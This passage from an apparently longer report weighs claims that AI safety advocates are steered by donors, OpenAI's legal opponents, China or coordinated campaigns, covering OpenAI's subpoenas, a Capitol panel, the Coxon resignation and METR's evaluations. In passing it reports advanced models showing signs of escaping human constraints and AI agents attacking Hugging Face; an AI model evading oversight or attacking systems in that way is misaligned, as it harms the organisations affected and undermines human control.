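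If researchers published the same warnings before applying for a grant as they did after receiving it, the grant did not create their opinion. A more informative test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, and check a few years later whether their views had moved apart. Investigators could also look for contracts that specify conclusions, and for grantees who lost their money after changing their minds. No one in this dispute has produced a study of this kind.

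The available evidence is mixed. Jeffrey Ladish, another speaker at the Berkeley event, left a job at Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI can evade human control, and later founded a non-profit for that research. He gave up a stake in the industry's success before he became one of the movement's best-known communicators. But most of the Frame fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety when they arrived, and some had previously made videos about romance novels or climate change. In their case, the money probably led to videos about AI that nobody would otherwise have made.

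Paid creators do not always adopt their sponsor's opinion. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's programme *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the various positions seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### OpenAI's demands

OpenAI had the legal power to seek the records that Sacks lacked. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, was suing to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. In February 2025 he had also led a $97.4 billion offer to buy it. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment, and in August the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that he must face them (Malay Mail, 2025). Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about the offer, but Meta told the court that it had not taken part (Fortune, 2025).

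The company therefore had good reason to wonder who else was helping Musk. That August it began sending subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to non-profits that had criticised its restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven. They included FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. Another was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53.

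A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, takes Calvin's side but prints OpenAI's statements and its demands at length. OpenAI wanted Encode's documents on:

- any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any money he had given or considered giving it
- any coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg concerning OpenAI
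- all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates
- OpenAI's governance and any change to its structure
- SB 53 and the bill's possible effect on OpenAI
- Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI, and any bid to buy the company

The demands about Musk fit OpenAI's stated suspicion. FLI was presumably on the list because Musk had been one of its major donors. The demand about SB 53 is much broader because it covers every private message about a bill that the legislature was still debating. OpenAI could have learned from those messages which legislators and former employees were talking to Encode, whether or not Musk was involved.

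Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon wrote that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He said the subpoenas' broad wording was standard because lawyers on each side usually negotiate it down. He also disputed the account of a surprise visit, saying the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand.

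Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only commented on how to align the bill with other standards. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI sent a letter asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

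### What OpenAI learned

In his public defence, Kwon cited no payment or message linking Musk or Meta to Encode or the Midas Project. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Encode objected to the demands and handed over nothing. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". His organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

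These denials don't amount to a full search of the records, so they don't rule out a hidden funder. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some materials and refused to respond about others, and that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when the period for collecting evidence closed. But OpenAI made the accusation, and after subpoenaing at least seven organisations it had shown the public nothing that supported it.

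Michael Page, a litigator who once worked at OpenAI, gave reasons to doubt the suspicion from the start. Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Ekō, the Midas Project and another recipient, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had filed no brief in the case. All of these groups had campaigned publicly against OpenAI's restructuring, and according to Page, all had criticised Musk too. Page had worked with several of them, so he was hardly neutral, but anyone can check his claim about who filed a brief.

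Field quotes a judge who said in August that the court was reconsidering its decision to let OpenAI collect evidence about Musk's offer, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about the offer and Meta's role for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI's demands to the non-profits were proper.

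Answering such demands is expensive even for a group with nothing to hide. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the groups would face high legal fees whether they searched their records or fought the subpoenas, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one said the dispute between OpenAI and Musk was the reason.

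The strongest criticism from inside OpenAI came from Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment. He wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his career at risk. Achiam agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him on public facts and engage constructively on SB 53. He warned against making the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

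OpenAI may have meant the subpoenas to intimidate, or it may have been careless. The journalist Timothy Lee thought it plausible that the company had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's defence weakens this explanation, because he called the subpoenas routine and did not say that anyone had overstepped.

In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, accused Musk and Zuckerberg of a coordinated effort against the company, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports. Even if the two men did cooperate, that wouldn't show that Encode or Johnston was working for them. In May a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had brought his claims too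 late, according to Fortune (2026).

Opposition to the restructuring had spread far beyond AI safety. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations that asked California's attorney general to reopen his agreement with OpenAI. Some of them could share a donor, but they also had their own reason to object, since they believed a charity was losing assets that belonged to the public.

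### The donors' answer and the case for disclosure

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could accelerate science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Adelstein added that the fact that wealthy people agree a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Both replies are sound on whether the warnings are true, but they do not address Stretton's question, which was whether a congressional office should let an interested foundation pay its staff.

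Legislators, readers and viewers have a good claim to know who pays the people advising them. A fellow could name the original donor as well as the non-profit that passes the money on, and stay out of decisions that affect the donor's investments. A newsroom could name the funder beside the article. American law requires political funds such as Leading the Future to report their donors but generally lets charities keep theirs from the public, so the safety groups' critics have a fair complaint on this point.

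With disclosure of that sort, everyone learns the same facts. A subpoena from OpenAI would have given the company its critics' private correspondence. Encode could publish every grant it receives without revealing which OpenAI employee had written to it about whistleblower protection. Page also notes that there is no general legal right to know who funds one's critics.

Disclosure may soon matter more. Pirate Wires (2026), a hostile observer of EA, estimated in August that share sales by AI companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy, much of it from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. An adviser whose salary comes from such a gift may be sincere about the danger of AI, but a senator would still want to know whether the donor owns shares in a company that the next bill will regulate.

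## Claims that safety advocates serve China, and China's own version

Donors with shares in AI companies gain when the American industry does well, but other critics believe that safety advocates are helping China, which wants it to do badly. These critics say China is racing the United States to build advanced AI, and that Americans who ask for a slowdown, even sincerely, give Chinese companies time to catch up. Some on the American right blame officials in Washington instead. Those who blame Beijing often cite the events of one evening in April 2026.

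### The evening at the Capitol

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, held a public discussion at the US Capitol about the existential risk of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that two of the four panellists worked in North America, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two joined by video from China. They were Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

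All four agreed that the best-known warnings were not overstated, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Zeng said that today's systems could already cause a catastrophe because people overestimate how much they understand. Xue complained that international efforts to govern AI were fragmented, partly because of tension between the two countries. He also called the idea of an AI race between them an "inaccurate narrative". Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Sanders also rejected that idea, which both American parties accept.

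The accusations began before the panel met. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, described the guests as closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party, under a line describing China as "desperate to use the left". Fox News pointed out that China's science ministry backs the committee that Xue chairs, and that Zeng also has ties to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Marc Andreessen also criticised the invitations, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could meet too.

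Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi were themselves preparing to discuss the risks of AI. In a statement from his office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sen. Bernie Sanders urged them to let leading scientists share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous behaviour.

### Contact, shared aims and direction

The contact between American safety advocates and people with official posts in China was public. The organisers streamed the discussion live, and Xue's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) published a transcript.

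Greenfield is worried that Xiaohu Zhu, a Chinese researcher who founded a centre for safe AI in China, endorsed an FLI statement. Zhu also belongs to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a Rome-based group that wants a treaty between China and the United States. But the statement's other endorsers included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a figure on the American nationalist right. People with opposing politics endorsed the statement, so Zhu's support doesn't make it a Chinese project.

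Shared aims are somewhat better evidence than contact, but people can want the same thing for different reasons. Proposals on which Beijing's interests should diverge from those of safety advocates are more useful to examine. China may well gain from New York State's halt on new data centres, which binds nobody in China, but it would gain much less from a treaty that also restrained its own laboratories. The Coalition wants a treaty with controls on AI in both countries, and one of its members, PauseAI US, wants a global pause. An advocate working for Beijing would presumably leave China out of the demand.

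The Washington Times argues only that AI safety advocacy benefits China. It estimates that China is three to six months behind the American frontier and argues that any American hesitation is therefore "a strategic advantage for China". It also sees a contradiction when Chinese institutions accelerate AI development while Chinese experts warn American policymakers against it. The argument about hesitation is reasonable when a restriction applies only to Americans. The argument about contradiction is weaker, because American companies also build AI quickly while some of their scientists warn about it.

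Greenfield's essay cites no payments or instructions from Beijing to safety advocates. He separately objects to the Coalition's plan for a powerful global body to control dangerous AI research, because he thinks the body could not be democratic with China in it. That objection does not depend on the plan's supporters being anyone's tools.

The Human Rights Foundation's notice *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) gives good reason to be careful with the Chinese guests. It warns that the state drives China's AI policy without open public debate, and that journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who challenge harms from AI have been "systematically silenced". Listeners therefore can't assume that Xue is free to criticise his government's AI programme, and his dismissal of the race suits that government. This is a reason to discount what he says about China, but it doesn't count against Tegmark, whose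 institute had asked for a pause three years earlier.

### Chinese posts about data centres

The best evidence of Chinese activity concerns opposition to data centres. In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute alleged in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* that foreign influence was arriving through Chinese state media, organisations linked to the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and money from foreign billionaires. According to Domino Theory, the institute's case against the Singham groups relies on a 2023 *New York Times* investigation that linked them to Chinese propaganda, and on similarities between Chinese talking points and the groups' statements on subjects such as export controls and the environment. Those similarities show, at most, that the groups share aims with China.

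The charge soon reached Congress, where Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department in June to investigate foreign efforts against American AI infrastructure, the Washington Free Beacon reports. Garry's List, a political website, extended the accusation to what it called the "AI doomerism movement", a label it applied to both crowded council meetings about data centres and demands for a pause.

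OpenAI later said it had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT the previous winter to write material against data centres, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, treats this as proof that China has interfered in an important policy debate. OpenAI needs data centres and gains if the public distrusts their opponents. But it could also see what the account holders had asked ChatGPT to write, so its report is much better evidence of an attempt to influence the debate than a list of similar slogans.

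It is less clear whether the attempt achieved anything. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that AI industry groups that blame China admitted they couldn't say precisely how many of the posts came from Chinese entities. Elena Schlossberg, a campaigner in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country ask her for help. Experts quoted in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted the claims about funding and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions. People can object to a data centre next door without believing that AI could cause human extinction, so we can learn little about safety researchers from evidence about such posts.

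### China's accusation against the Americans

Chinese officials are also suspicious of American warnings. In September 2026, after a week of alarm in Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity, China rebuffed what it considered "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could destroy social stability. Chen and Cotton both worry about outsiders manipulating public opinion, but Chen worries that they will use AI to do it, while Cotton worries about their influence on what people think of AI.

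Some commentators also looked for motives behind the fear of AI. An October article in China Tech Bite was titled *U.S. "AI Doomsday": The Economic and Political Stakes Behind it*, a title that would also fit many Western essays that attribute this fear to somebody's interests.

Other Chinese publications took the danger more seriously. On 10 September Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in part by Cowhig, 2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

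The American and Chinese accusations can't both be right about where the warnings come from. In the American version, Beijing promotes fear of AI so that the United States will slow down. In the Chinese version, Americans exaggerate the danger for their own purposes. If the Chinese government wanted to slow down Americans, it could spread fear abroad while denying the danger at home, but it would have little reason to print the warnings in *Qiushi*, a journal for the party's own members. If the warnings were an American device for controlling the world's AI rules, the party would have no reason to repeat them.

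Weaker versions of both stories could be true at the same time. An American pause might help Chinese companies, and global rules written in Washington might help American ones. *Qiushi* may also have had a political reason to publish its essay, since a danger common to all countries strengthens China's claim to a say in the rules. In that case, each government would be using a warning it had not invented.

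### The nuclear freeze movement

The American government investigated a very similar accusation in the early 1980s. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg and other peace campaigners published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. The "freeze" became a mass movement, and on 12 June 1982 an estimated half a million to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York.

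That October, President Reagan passed some demonstrators on his way to address veterans in Ohio. In *Remarks in Columbus to Members of Ohio Veterans Organizations*, Reagan (1982) said that the movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating sincere people. He also argued against the policy itself, saying that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage, cancel a new American bomber and weaken the American negotiators in Geneva.

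On 11 November a reporter asked Reagan for evidence of foreign involvement in the freeze movement. He said there was plenty, and that foreign agents had been sent to "help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going". The next day reporters asked his spokesman, Larry Speakes, for evidence other than a *Reader's Digest* article, and he listed several government reports. A television report in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* (1982) noted that two of them, from the State Department and the House Intelligence Committee, didn't mention the American freeze movement. In the same broadcast Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said the intelligence agencies had never made "the least suggestion" that Soviet influences were behind it.

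Forsberg answered the *Reader's Digest* article in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, published in The Christian Science Monitor. The article had implied that the campaign had a Soviet origin because its founding conference, in March 1981, came a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech. Forsberg pointed out that the campaign's call was already a year old by then and that conference planning had begun in September 1980. The two Soviet guests at the conference had been invited to speak publicly. They were unenthusiastic about a freeze and urged the Americans to ratify an existing arms treaty instead.

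### What the investigators found

The House Intelligence Committee heard secret testimony on Soviet influence in July 1982 and released most of it late that year. Edward O'Malley, a senior FBI official, testified that officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. But he did not attribute the large turnout in New York to communist groups. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, concluded that the hearings provided no evidence that the Soviets directly managed or manipulated the freeze movement.

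Reagan's defenders responded by weakening the accusation, which made it much easier to defend but much less serious. The *Wall Street Journal* complained in an editorial, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983), that Boland had denied something nobody alleged, although Reagan had said foreign agents helped create the movement. The newspaper was willing to call it manipulation if communists had drawn attention away from Soviet weapons. In January 1983 a White House official wrote that the testimony supported the president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence".

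The FBI's fullest public account came in March 1983, when a congressman released part of a secret report. The excerpt appears in the Congressional Record's *Young Releases FBI Report* (1983). The FBI described a chain of control from Moscow, in which the Soviet Communist Party gave money and instructions to the American Communist Party, whose members led the U.S. Peace Council. The council had at least one seat on the executive committee for the June demonstration, and one of the council's officials organised the logistics.

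The council's representatives wanted the demonstration to criticise only American weapons. After a quarrel, the committee compromised on a text that addressed all nuclear powers but made the US government its "primary focus". So the Soviets probably gained something from their efforts, much as Yandle's bootleggers do when they shape the details of a law.

Even so, the FBI did not believe the Soviets controlled the demonstration or the movement. It found that the overwhelming majority of marchers belonged to independent groups and had "legitimate concerns about nuclear weapons". The Michigan Daily (1983), carrying an Associated Press story, reported that the FBI had contradicted Reagan but agreed that the Soviets had some influence. The FBI also warned that the Soviets thought a campaign could succeed without their control.

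The FBI said it was extremely difficult to judge how much the Soviets were influencing peace groups that already wanted the same things. It quoted an earlier intelligence memorandum that called the exact Soviet contribution to such a movement "impossible to determine objectively". A newspaper columnist with a list of conference guests is unlikely to measure this kind of influence if trained investigators with access to secret sources could not.

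The FBI learned more from disagreements between peace activists and Moscow. The head of the Soviet Peace Committee refused to send delegates to a 1983 peace conference in West Berlin because its organisers blamed East and West equally and wanted both superpowers to remove their nuclear weapons from Europe. East Germany arrested twelve pacifists who had applied to attend. The organisers were plainly not taking orders from Moscow on the issue that mattered most to the Soviets.

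The same kind of evidence could settle part of the argument about China. For example, investigators might find that a group funded by the Chinese government sat on the committee drafting an AI safety statement and persuaded the other members to drop a demand on Chinese laboratories.

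## The campaign against Jacob Coxon and METR in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days critics were calling his resignation a planned operation and looking for a hidden organiser. They also attacked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the White House joined in.

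### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. In a seven-post thread, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt" and said many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

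The announcement had over 115 million views by the next evening, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) Axios interview with Coxon. By 13 September it had 169 million. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026).

Coxon's main factual claim was about what people inside the companies believe, and some of them confirmed it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. Readers who distrust Coxon can therefore check this claim against what his colleagues said.

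Coxon had also given up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Mills that he had left after four months, and employees receive their shares only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor that might benefit from bad news about Anthropic. But he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and the slowdown he wanted would have cost both of them money.

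Anthropic probably wasn't using Coxon, since he criticized the company publicly. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He was harsher in a question-and-answer session on X a week after resigning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, he blamed Anthropic for largely starting the latest race to build AI that can improve itself, and said its leaders were too wary of the American and Chinese governments to believe in negotiation.

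### Goertzel's argument that effective altruists planned it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, accepted the story at first but changed his mind after his son looked into Coxon's past. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and says he would probably hire him if Coxon held other views. But he argues that the resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by a movement Coxon had joined before he worked at either company.

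Goertzel's evidence is mostly biographical:

- In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London institution that describes itself as a "college of political technology" and has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Capital Research Center. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public.
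- The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, has long advised people to take jobs at leading AI companies and change them from within.
- Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which tells the public what the next few years of AI may bring.

If the first two points are right, Coxon probably knew the arguments about AI risk before he trained a large model. Goertzel can fairly object to news stories about a programmer who suddenly became afraid of his own work. But Coxon didn't tell that story in his thread or say there when he had started to worry.

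His fear of AI in 2021 is also poor evidence that somebody put him up to resigning in 2026, because he didn't need a publicist to give him the idea. The scholarship, if he received it, may show who supported him four years earlier, but not who chose the date of his resignation. 80,000 Hours gave its advice to all its readers, and taking a job to change a company isn't the same as planning to leave it publicly. Goertzel offers only a hunch about the timing, that it probably "wasn't a tremendous coincidence".

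Coxon would find it hard to clear himself, even though he lost shares by leaving two months before they vested. The loss is evidence of his sincerity, which Goertzel accepts. But someone who already believes there is a plan can say that the loss served it by making his warning more convincing. If Coxon had stayed and kept the shares, the same person could have said he was protecting his investment.

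### The public relations firm

The most specific evidence of planning came on 24 September, when Pirate Wires published *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026). The article relied on unnamed sources, who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. DEY. represents many prominent AI safety advocates. One source, described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known safety advocate, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

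Most people whose post reached 100 million views would need help with interview requests, so the bookings alone prove little. Coxon's denial matters more, because he misled the public about who was helping him if he was already working with DEY. when he made it, though the denial was true at the time if the firm approached him afterwards. In its post about the story, Pirate Wires gave no date for the denial or for when he started working with the firm.

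The claim about Soares would be more serious if true, because it would mean that somebody outside Anthropic knew about the resignation in advance and prepared to exploit it. This use claim would be easier to check than most claims in this dispute, because emails between DEY. and the broadcasters would show when the firm booked Soares and what it told them. But if the emails confirmed the claim, they would point to Coxon as a knowing participant in a publicity campaign, which is a different accusation from being a useful idiot.

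Obsolete, a newsletter by a critic of the AI industry, dismissed the talk of a plot. It argued that no "astroturf" campaign (a fake grassroots movement) could produce 100 million views in a day, and that if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image". This is a good answer to the claim that publicists created the public's interest, though it doesn't rule out that they helped to direct it. Obsolete attributed much of the interest to the news in July that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

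The accusation had grown by the end of October. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang claimed that they exploited the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed in July by about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies.

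Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter, and Wang traced the backgrounds of the people who run Guidelight. One of them, Page Hedley, has had an account on the effective altruism movement's online forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. He later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. These connections are real, but they mostly show that people who had been in effective altruist circles for a decade helped with a letter about AI risk. Wang doesn't explain how they could have controlled the 1,300 employees who signed it.

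Wang also noted that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and that both had accepted donations linked to Anthropic. If those donations influenced the bills, that would be a company influencing Congress, which takes different evidence to show than a plot by a philosophical movement. Effective altruists hadn't caused the attack, though they could exploit it.

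### Why METR became a target

METR measures what advanced AI models can do and reviews companies' assessments of the risks. It was little known to the public until September, when Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He named METR as an example of such an evaluator and committed Anthropic to providing this access immediately. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

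On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom Online attacked this idea in its article on the "AI safety blob". "Blob" is Washington slang for an entrenched establishment, and the foundation had previously used it for people who policed disinformation on social media. It argues that AI safety now works as a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors pay journalists to cover the risks, and the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators. The foundation's main worry is free speech, since whoever decides which AI systems are "safe" may influence what those systems tell people.

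Its best example of someone who moved from one field to the other is Aviv Ovadya. In May 2023 OpenAI named him to a committee advising on grants for experiments in letting the public help set AI rules. According to the foundation's summary, he had once advocated "special censorship measures against Donald Trump". The article's evidence is a 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board in which he outlined alternatives to simply banning Trump or restoring his account. They included a seven-day delay before posts appeared, limits on how often Trump could post, and a test that readers might have to pass before seeing posts that broke the rules.

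The measures Ovadya described would certainly have restricted Trump's speech, and a reader can reasonably dislike them. But they were milder than Facebook's suspension of Trump's account, which had been in force since January 2021. The foundation also links Ovadya to Hamilton 68, a dashboard that it says falsely labelled American social media users as Russian bots. The link is a fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, which created the dashboard. The fellowship doesn't show that he worked on Hamilton 68. Advising on public participation is also different from the job that Amodei proposed for METR.

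The case against METR itself is weaker. The foundation's summary says that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. The first point, even if true, has no bearing on whether METR measures a model's abilities correctly. The second is plausible, because RAND has done research for the American military since the 1940s. But a partner's government contracts don't mean the government controls METR, and at the time, Trump administration officials were attacking the AI safety movement.

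The comparison with censorship overstates METR's power, because METR can only publish what it finds, while social media companies could delete posts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is far too weak to be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, isn't independent, and can lose its access whenever Anthropic chooses. Gyges suspects that presenting METR as a serious check may be an attempt to avoid real oversight.

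The charge about independence relies partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. These ties are more troubling than anyone's opinions on immigration, because people may be slow to embarrass their friends even when no one asks them to be lenient.

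METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offer some evidence about METR's independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the evaluators didn't change their conclusions. But they based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the report against other evidence.

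The terms were better for a second review, published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied a large amount of private data and could remove only information that wasn't public, and METR could say whether Anthropic had removed any. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

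This result doesn't fit either accusation very well. An organisation that depended on public alarm would have little reason to call the risk low. If METR were protecting Anthropic, it would probably have kept quiet about the threshold. Two reviews are limited evidence, though, and Anthropic still decides how much METR can see.

Anthropic tried to answer some of the objections in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), which announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators. A ban on owning shares removes one financial incentive, but it can't remove friendships or prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

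### The White House joins in

In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called the effective altruism movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

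The White House reposted the slogan, according to Johnston. Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". That accusation goes further than calling researchers useful idiots, because a hoax requires someone who knows the story is false. Coxon gave up his shares, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still employed at Anthropic. These actions suggest that both men believed what they said about AI, even if they were wrong.

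Trump's dismissal is also hard to reconcile with an agreement his White House sponsored. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Officials could support outside evaluation while objecting to METR, or support outside evaluation for reasons unrelated to human extinction. But if outside evaluators are part of a plot to control AI, as the Foundation for Freedom Online suggests, the administration helped that plot by sponsoring the accord.

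Effective altruism was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of its members leaned left, 75% were white, 68.8% were male, and their average age was 32.4. Some members have advocated open borders. Opponents could therefore portray the movement as a small, strange elite and apply that picture to anyone who wanted AI regulation. The administration also had reasons to resist a slowdown in AI development, because it worried about losing ground to China and about a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had driven up.

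The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the campaign began. We can't tell from one poll whether the campaign backfired, especially since the respondents had also been hearing about Coxon for two weeks. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) shows that the movement was still facing accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism in November.

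### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project spent several weeks studying who was attacking the safety advocates. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new AI regulation unnecessary.

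All nine had been around for some time, and each one rose sharply straight after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's proposal. Johnston attributes much of the activity to overlapping accounts with ties to the AI industry or the administration. He names these:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political advocacy groups affiliated with the industry
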